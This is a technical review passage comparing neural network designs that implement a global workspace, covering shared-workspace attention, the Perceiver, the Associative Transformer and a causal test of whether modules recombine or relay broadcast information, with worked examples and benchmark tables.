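Every reader uses the same weights w, so the attention matrix has identical rows and rank one. Ordinary attention produces such a matrix only when the scores allow it. Sinkhorn's algorithm permits it only if every content has an equal share, but here w can concentrate on any content. The readers' queries no longer affect what they receive. If w spreads its weight, the result is still a blend, so a single winner also requires one high score or the hard competition with k = 1.

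With several slots, the readers have something to choose between again. Suppose that a workspace has two slots, and that their queries give A, B and C the same scores as readers 1 and 3 did in the original example. Slot 1 then holds mostly A, with weights of 0.91, 0.05 and 0.05, and slot 2 holds mostly C, with weights of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. If reader 1 scores the two slots 2 and 0, reader 2 scores both 0, and reader 3 scores them 0 and 2, the combined weights are:

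| Reader | Weight on slots 1 and 2 | Weight on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.81, 0.05, 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.48, 0.08, 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.12, 0.88 | 0.15, 0.11, 0.75 |

Readers 1 and 3 have different winners, so each reader again has its own contest, but only among the slots. The shared contest still decides what is available, so a content that loses in every slot is lost to every reader. In ordinary attention, reader 2 gave B 0.91 of its weight. Here, no reader can give B more than 0.11, the largest weight B has in any slot.

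The rank limits the variety of the rows but not the number of winners. Suppose slot 1 holds 0.50 of A and 0.45 of B, and slot 2 holds 0.50 of C and 0.45 of B. The largest share is A for a reader that relies on slot 1, C for one that relies on slot 2, and B for one that mixes the slots evenly, so two slots produce three winners. Hard competition with k = 1 prevents this because each slot holds a single content.

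Baars's theatre can also hold several items on its stage, but one spotlight picks out the same item for the whole audience, whereas each reader in the design of Goyal and colleagues attends to the items separately.

Their actual layer is more complicated than A = SW. The old contents of the slots compete with the new contents from the specialists, so a slot can keep what it holds if that scores well enough. Two learned gates then set how much of the result enters the slot and how much of the previous vector stays. The gates depend on the average input to all the specialists, so a specialist that loses can still affect how much a slot changes. The layer also has several heads, each with its own contest for every slot. These details don't change the one-slot result, because every reader still receives the same vector.

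### A separate workspace for each position

In a transformer that generates text, a single workspace would let positions receive information from later ones, which the causal mask prevents. During training, the network predicts all the tokens of a text at once, so if every position wrote to and read from one workspace, the position predicting the fifth token could read that token there. Goyal and colleagues therefore restrict communication to earlier positions and keep a separate version of the workspace for each position.

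This undoes much of what the shared queries achieved. Take one slot per workspace, and suppose that all the copies start with the same contents, so that they issue the same query and give tokens 1, 2 and 3 the scores 2, 1 and 0:

| Workspace of | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The table is an ordinary causal attention matrix with one row for each position. At this stage, the rows still give the same relative weights to the tokens that the mask lets them share. For example, positions 2 and 3 both weight token 1 about 2.7 times as heavily as token 2. After the first layer, the copies hold different contents, so their next queries can differ. Each position then has its own contest again, even with one slot.

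In a second version, Goyal and colleagues added a workspace to a modular transformer that splits each position's vector among four mechanisms, each with its own weights. The mechanisms at each position compete to write to that position's two-slot workspace, and all four read from it. Ordinary self-attention within each mechanism moves information between positions. "Global" has a clearer meaning in this version, because the workspace is shared across the parts of the network at one position. The J-space of a language model similarly serves many circuits at one position but holds different concepts at the next.

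They tested this version on WikiText-103, which contains 103 million tokens from Wikipedia. The workspace lowered the modular transformer's perplexity, most when only two of the four mechanisms could write. However, the modular transformer had done poorly on this data without the workspace, and the comparison did not include a standard transformer. The result shows that a workspace can improve a network whose parts communicate badly, but not that it has an advantage over ordinary attention.

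### How well the shared workspace performs

The CATER benchmark consists of videos in which objects move around a six-by-six grid and sometimes cover one another. The model has to name the cell where one particular object ends up, so a random guess is right 2.8 per cent of the time. Goyal and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| Model | Correct cell (%) | Correct cell among top five guesses (%) |
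|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 70.83 ± 0.44 | 87.8 ± 0.08 |
| Workspace with hard competition (k = 5) | 71.07 ± 0.04 | 88.6 ± 0.49 |
| Workspace with soft competition | 71.33 ± 0.34 | 88.3 ± 0.05 |

They conclude that the workspace models outperform pairwise attention. But the larger gain in the first column is 0.50 points, about the size of the errors, and the results for soft and hard competition are just as difficult to tell apart. The workspace was also barely a bottleneck in this test. Each video entered the transformer as a sequence of ten vectors, and the workspace had eight slots, so the combined matrix in a head could have rank eight out of a possible ten.

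A test with bouncing balls says more about capacity. The model predicts how the balls will move, and the adjusted Rand index measures how well it assigns different balls to different modules. A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one about 0. The baseline is a modular network called SCOFF, whose modules communicate in pairs:

| Workspace slots | Grouping score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
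| None (baseline) | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

Performance in the table rises sharply between two and five slots and falls between eight and ten, and two slots did worse than no workspace. Goyal and colleagues read the fall as support for limited capacity. The gain is large but depends on choosing the right number of slots, which the theory does not specify. The best results came with five and eight slots, where each reader still selects among the slots separately. The comparison does not include the one-slot case, in which all readers must select the same slot.

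Other tests favour the workspace more consistently. Goyal and colleagues trained recurrent modules on 36 pairs of Atari games, one game after the other. The median score ratio in favour of the workspace was 1.13 on the first game and 1.11 on the second, which suggests that the second game interfered less with the first and benefited more from it. On Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of questions about coloured shapes, transformers with a workspace learned faster than those without one and did better on questions about both single objects and relations between objects.

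Two variations on the Sort-of-CLEVR test help explain why. Applying ordinary self-attention twice in each layer, which lets information pass through an intermediate position as it would through a slot, performed clearly worse than the workspace. Resetting the slots at every layer made learning much slower. This second result shows that the layer benefits from queries that depend on what the workspace already holds, which matters for the comparison with global workspace theory.

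Some of these findings held up when researchers with a competing design tested them. In *Associative Transformer*, Sun, Ochiai and colleagues (2023) retrained the shared workspace with its developers' recommended settings, alongside ordinary vision transformers and a design of their own. On Sort-of-CLEVR questions about relations, the shared workspace answered 73.4 per cent correctly and the largest vision transformer 63.4 per cent, though the transformer had many times as many parameters.

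The order was reversed on another task, in which the model has to say whether three clusters of points form an equilateral triangle. Goyal and colleagues had found that the workspace made a transformer faster to train and more accurate. In the comparison by Sun and colleagues, the shared workspace reached 91.7 per cent and the smallest vision transformer 99.5 per cent. The gap could come from size, since the transformer had 14.9 million parameters and the workspace model had 2.2 million. But making the workspace model deeper, or giving each layer its own weights, lowered its score on this task.

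### Where the shared queries come from

Several other architectures have the same two-step structure and differ mainly in what determines the queries for the write step. In the Set Transformer, which Juho Lee and colleagues introduced in 2019, these queries come from a few learned vectors called inducing points. Each input element then reads from the results. The combined matrix is again SW, and with a single inducing point, every element would receive the same content.

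The inducing points stay fixed after training, and the network does not carry the intermediate results from one layer to the next. Goyal and colleagues argue that such a bottleneck cannot adjust to a new input. The winning contents still vary because the keys come from the input, but the criterion for winning stays the same. In their CATER test, the Set Transformer got 65.3 per cent of the cells right, 6 points less than their own model. Both models have a bottleneck, so the gap probably comes more from persistence or the gates than from limited capacity.

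The Perceiver, which Andrew Jaegle and colleagues introduced in 2021, repeatedly updates its queries. A set of latent vectors supplies the queries and reads from the input by cross-attention. The latent vectors then exchange information by self-attention and read from the input again. As Goyal and colleagues point out, this version does not maintain separate representations of the specialists, so no specialists receive a broadcast. A later version, Perceiver IO, adds a step in which output queries read from the latent vectors.

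Juliani, Kanai and Sasai (2022), in *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace*, tested how closely this design matches the predictions of global workspace theory. They treated the four quadrants of an image as four sensory modules, added a motor module for the answer, and divided the workspace into four slots. At each time step the workspace reads from the modules, applies self-attention among its slots, and sends the result back out.

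They compared the full model with three reduced ones. One kept its memory unchanged between reading and sending, with no self-attention. Another replaced both cross-attention steps with fixed connections, and the third made both changes. The tasks included naming a digit that appeared in a different quadrant from the one used in training, and recalling the digit shown two steps earlier while a paler distractor was on screen. In the hardest task, a symbol told the model to report the sum, minimum or maximum of certain digits, and later marks showed which quadrants counted. The accuracies were:

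| Model | Digit in a new place | Recall with distractor | Cued calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| No self-attention | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| No cross-attention | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Cross-attention clearly mattered when a digit moved, because fixed connections tie each quadrant to its own role. It is less certain that self-attention mattered. Juliani and colleagues write that only the full model rose above chance on the cued calculation, but in their table the model without self-attention has the same accuracy as the full model, 0.56. On a simpler task with a distractor, the model without self-attention did better than the full one, 0.91 against 0.74.

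These tasks measure whether the workspace can select and hold information, but not whether it broadcasts that information, since the score depends only on the motor module and the tasks never require several modules to act on the same content. Researchers also disagree about whether the Perceiver has a bottleneck. Juliani and colleagues think it meets the theory's requirements, while Sun and colleagues classify both versions as lacking a limited-capacity bottleneck. They probably disagree because the Perceiver has few slots but does not limit how many inputs can write to them.

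### Spreading the wins

The Associative Transformer of Sun and colleagues limits writing more strictly but adds a rule that works against a common winner. Its workspace layer pools the patches of all the images in a training batch. For one set of small photographs, about 32,800 patches compete for 512 places in each head. The queries come from 32 learned, low-dimensional slots, which change slowly from batch to batch. Every patch then reads from the slots through a Hopfield network, a memory that moves an input towards the stored patterns it most resembles. Different patches can resemble different slots, so each patch can read something different, as in the other designs with several slots.

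The additional rule is a training penalty called the balance loss. For each content, it computes the total attention weight from all slots (the content's column sum) and the number of slots that selected it. The penalty on each quantity is its variance across contents divided by the square of its mean.

Suppose three slots choose among A, B and C, and all give their whole weight to B. The column sums are 0, 3 and 0, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The counts are also 0, 3 and 0, so the total penalty is 2 + 2 = 4. If each slot gives its whole weight to a different content, the column sums and counts are all 1 and the penalty is zero. Training therefore pushes the slots to choose different contents.

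Removing the balance loss lowered the model's average accuracy on three image tasks from 79.7 to 78.7 per cent. Sun and colleagues want the slots to specialise, and in trained models different slots did attend to different regions of an image. The balance loss is compatible with a workspace that holds many contents at once, but it discourages the slots from agreeing on one content for all readers.

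The bottleneck made a larger difference. Replacing it with dense attention lowered the average to 73.8 per cent, below the 77.4 per cent the model reached with no workspace layer. But much of the benefit seems to come from training, because Sun and colleagues freeze the memory when they evaluate the model. The slots then hold general patterns learned from earlier images, whereas a global workspace holds information about the current situation. Switching off the competitive attention at test time lowered accuracy on the small photographs only from 84.59 to 84.50 per cent. Sun and colleagues still describe the attention as important at test time. Their stronger evidence is that accuracy fell from 30.1 to 28.7 per cent on photographs of pets and from 76.8 to 75.2 per cent on the questions about relations.

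### Broadcast without a contest

A shared workspace can also deliver content without any competition for access. In *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023) connected a vision module and a language module through one shared space. They trained each module on its own type of data and then froze it. Encoders translate each module's representations into the shared space, and decoders translate them from there into either module's format.

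They set two criteria for calling such a network a global workspace. A picture and its description must produce the same representation in the shared space, and the decoders must be able to turn that representation back into the format of each module. CLIP, which aligns images with captions, meets the first criterion but not the second, because it has no decoders. A network trained only to translate between pictures and text could meet the second and still fail the first, by using two unrelated internal spaces, one for each direction.

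Training combined matched pairs of pictures and descriptions with cycle consistency, which means that a picture translated into text and back should match the original. Cycle consistency does not require matched descriptions, so the network can also learn from unpaired data. The network needed between a quarter and a seventh as many matched pairs as a fully supervised network to align the two formats and translate between them.

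Devillers and colleagues left out competition because only one of the two modules occupies the workspace at a time. In the combined matrix, every reader has the same row, which gives a weight of 1 to either the picture or the text, but the input determines that row rather than a contest. The design meets the theory's requirement for broadcast but does not address selection, which Devillers and colleagues leave for later work with more modules.

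### Checking that a workspace does the computing

*MANAR* (Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits, 2026) extends multi-head attention with a central workspace built from a trainable memory of abstract concepts. The motivation is that ordinary attention lets every position communicate with every other but has no bottleneck and no mechanism for integrating information globally.

Building a workspace into a network does not show how the trained network uses it. A module that gives the right answer may have combined the workspace's broadcast with its own knowledge, or it may have passed on an answer that another module had already computed. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, call the first recombination and the second relay, and argue that only recombination is the kind of use that global workspace theory describes. Measuring accuracy cannot distinguish the two, and neither can switching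 off the workspace, since both kinds of network fail without it.

He and Wu built a small language model, AFGW, in which they could trace every route between modules. It has 6.9 million parameters and four modules. One reads facts about who holds each object, such as "The holder of football is Jeff", and another reads facts about where each person is. The other two have no memory and only compete for the workspace. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine facts from different modules.

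AFGW computes each token in four rounds. In each round, every module writes a packet, and the workspace broadcasts

b = Σ_e π_e p_e

where p_e is the packet of module e. The weights π come from one softmax over the four modules and an empty option. Every module receives the same b, so in each round the combined matrix has identical rows, as with one slot. The empty option can take weight away from all the modules, like the zero-valued key that Gu and colleagues gave to their attention heads, so the workspace can stay almost empty when nothing deserves a place. Differences between readers enter only after delivery, when each module uses the broadcast to query its own memory.

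Their protocol has four tests:

1. **Dependence.** Set every broadcast to zero. Questions that need facts from two modules should become much harder, and questions that need only one module's facts should not.
2. **Use of content.** Replace the packet that holds the missing fact with the packet that the same module wrote for a different input, and see how the answer changes.
3. **Mechanism.** Keep the replacement packet but restore the receiving module's original memory queries, or keep the original broadcast and install the changed queries. This shows whether the content acts by changing what the module looks up.
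4. **Breadth.** In a variant of the model, deliver one packet to three receiving modules that hold different facts, and repeat the tests on each.

The second test is the central one, and He and Wu chose its inputs so that each explanation predicts a different answer. The original input puts Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital. The other input gives Bill the football and puts him in the kitchen. After the swap, the answer to "Where is the football?" reveals what the receiving module did:

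| What the receiving module does with the new packet | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Relays the answer from the other input | Kitchen |
| Learns that Bill has the football and looks up Bill in its own memory | Hospital |

He and Wu checked the test on small networks they had trained, some built to relay and others to recombine, and it classified all 4,096 cases correctly. They then applied it to trained workspace models and found all three outcomes. A model in which one module could read every fact barely used its broadcast. Two other models differed only in their training data, and one relayed while the other recombined, although they had the same accuracy and gave the same results when the channel was switched off and in a standard swap.

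The four main AFGW models could recombine information, answering 98 per cent of new two-part questions correctly. Switching off the workspace lowered this accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on questions that needed only one module by at most 2.3 points. The swap produced the hospital type of answer in 97 per cent of 2,048 cases, against 0.4 per cent without it. Restoring the original memory queries undid this effect in 2,047 cases, and installing only the changed queries reproduced it in 2,047. The broadcast therefore acted by changing what the receiving module looked up.

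These results come from tiny worlds of four people, four objects and four places, and from a network whose modules can communicate only through the workspace. He and Wu report that the method also works at a known interface inside a pretrained transformer. The swap tests whether modules use a broadcast, not whether contents competed to enter it. Its logic also applies to one of He and Wu's variants that removes the competition by fixing each routing weight at one fifth.

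The protocol also affects how to read the earlier evidence. Goyal and colleagues found better accuracy with a workspace, but that does not show whether the specialists recombine what they receive or relay it. A small loss after an ablation is also ambiguous. When He and Wu gave the modules a second route, switching off the workspace made it look almost unnecessary, but the swap still showed that the modules used it. The Associative Transformer also has a second route, because it keeps ordinary self-attention alongside its workspace layer. The tiny drop after switching off its competitive attention therefore does not prove that this attention contributes nothing.

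### The designs side by side

The table compares the designs on the features that the theory requires. "Selection depends on current state" means that what the workspace or the modules currently hold helps determine which contents win. "Recurrence" means that the workspace's contents feed into a later round of the same contest.

| Design | One contest for all readers | Limited slots | Delivery to all | Selection depends on current state | Recurrence |
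|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | No, one per reader | No | Only if the rows happen to agree | Yes, through each reader's query | No |
| Shared workspace | One per slot in each head, after which readers choose among slots | Yes, 2 to 10 in the tests | Yes, but each position has its own copy when generating text | Yes, through the slots' contents | Yes, across time steps or layers |
| Set Transformer | One per slot in each head, after which readers choose among slots | Yes | Yes | Partly, because the queries are fixed | No |
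| Perceiver | One per slot in each head | Yes, 4 in the workspace tests | Only in versions with an output step | Yes, through the slots' contents | Yes, at each time step in the workspace tests |
| Associative Transformer | One per slot in each head, with a penalty for shared winners | Yes, 32 or 128 | Yes, though readers choose among slots | Partly, because the memory is frozen after training | Only between training batches |
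| Workspace for vision and language | No contest | Yes, one shared space | Yes | No | Only as a training check |
| AFGW | Yes | Yes, one message | Yes | Yes | Yes, four rounds per token |
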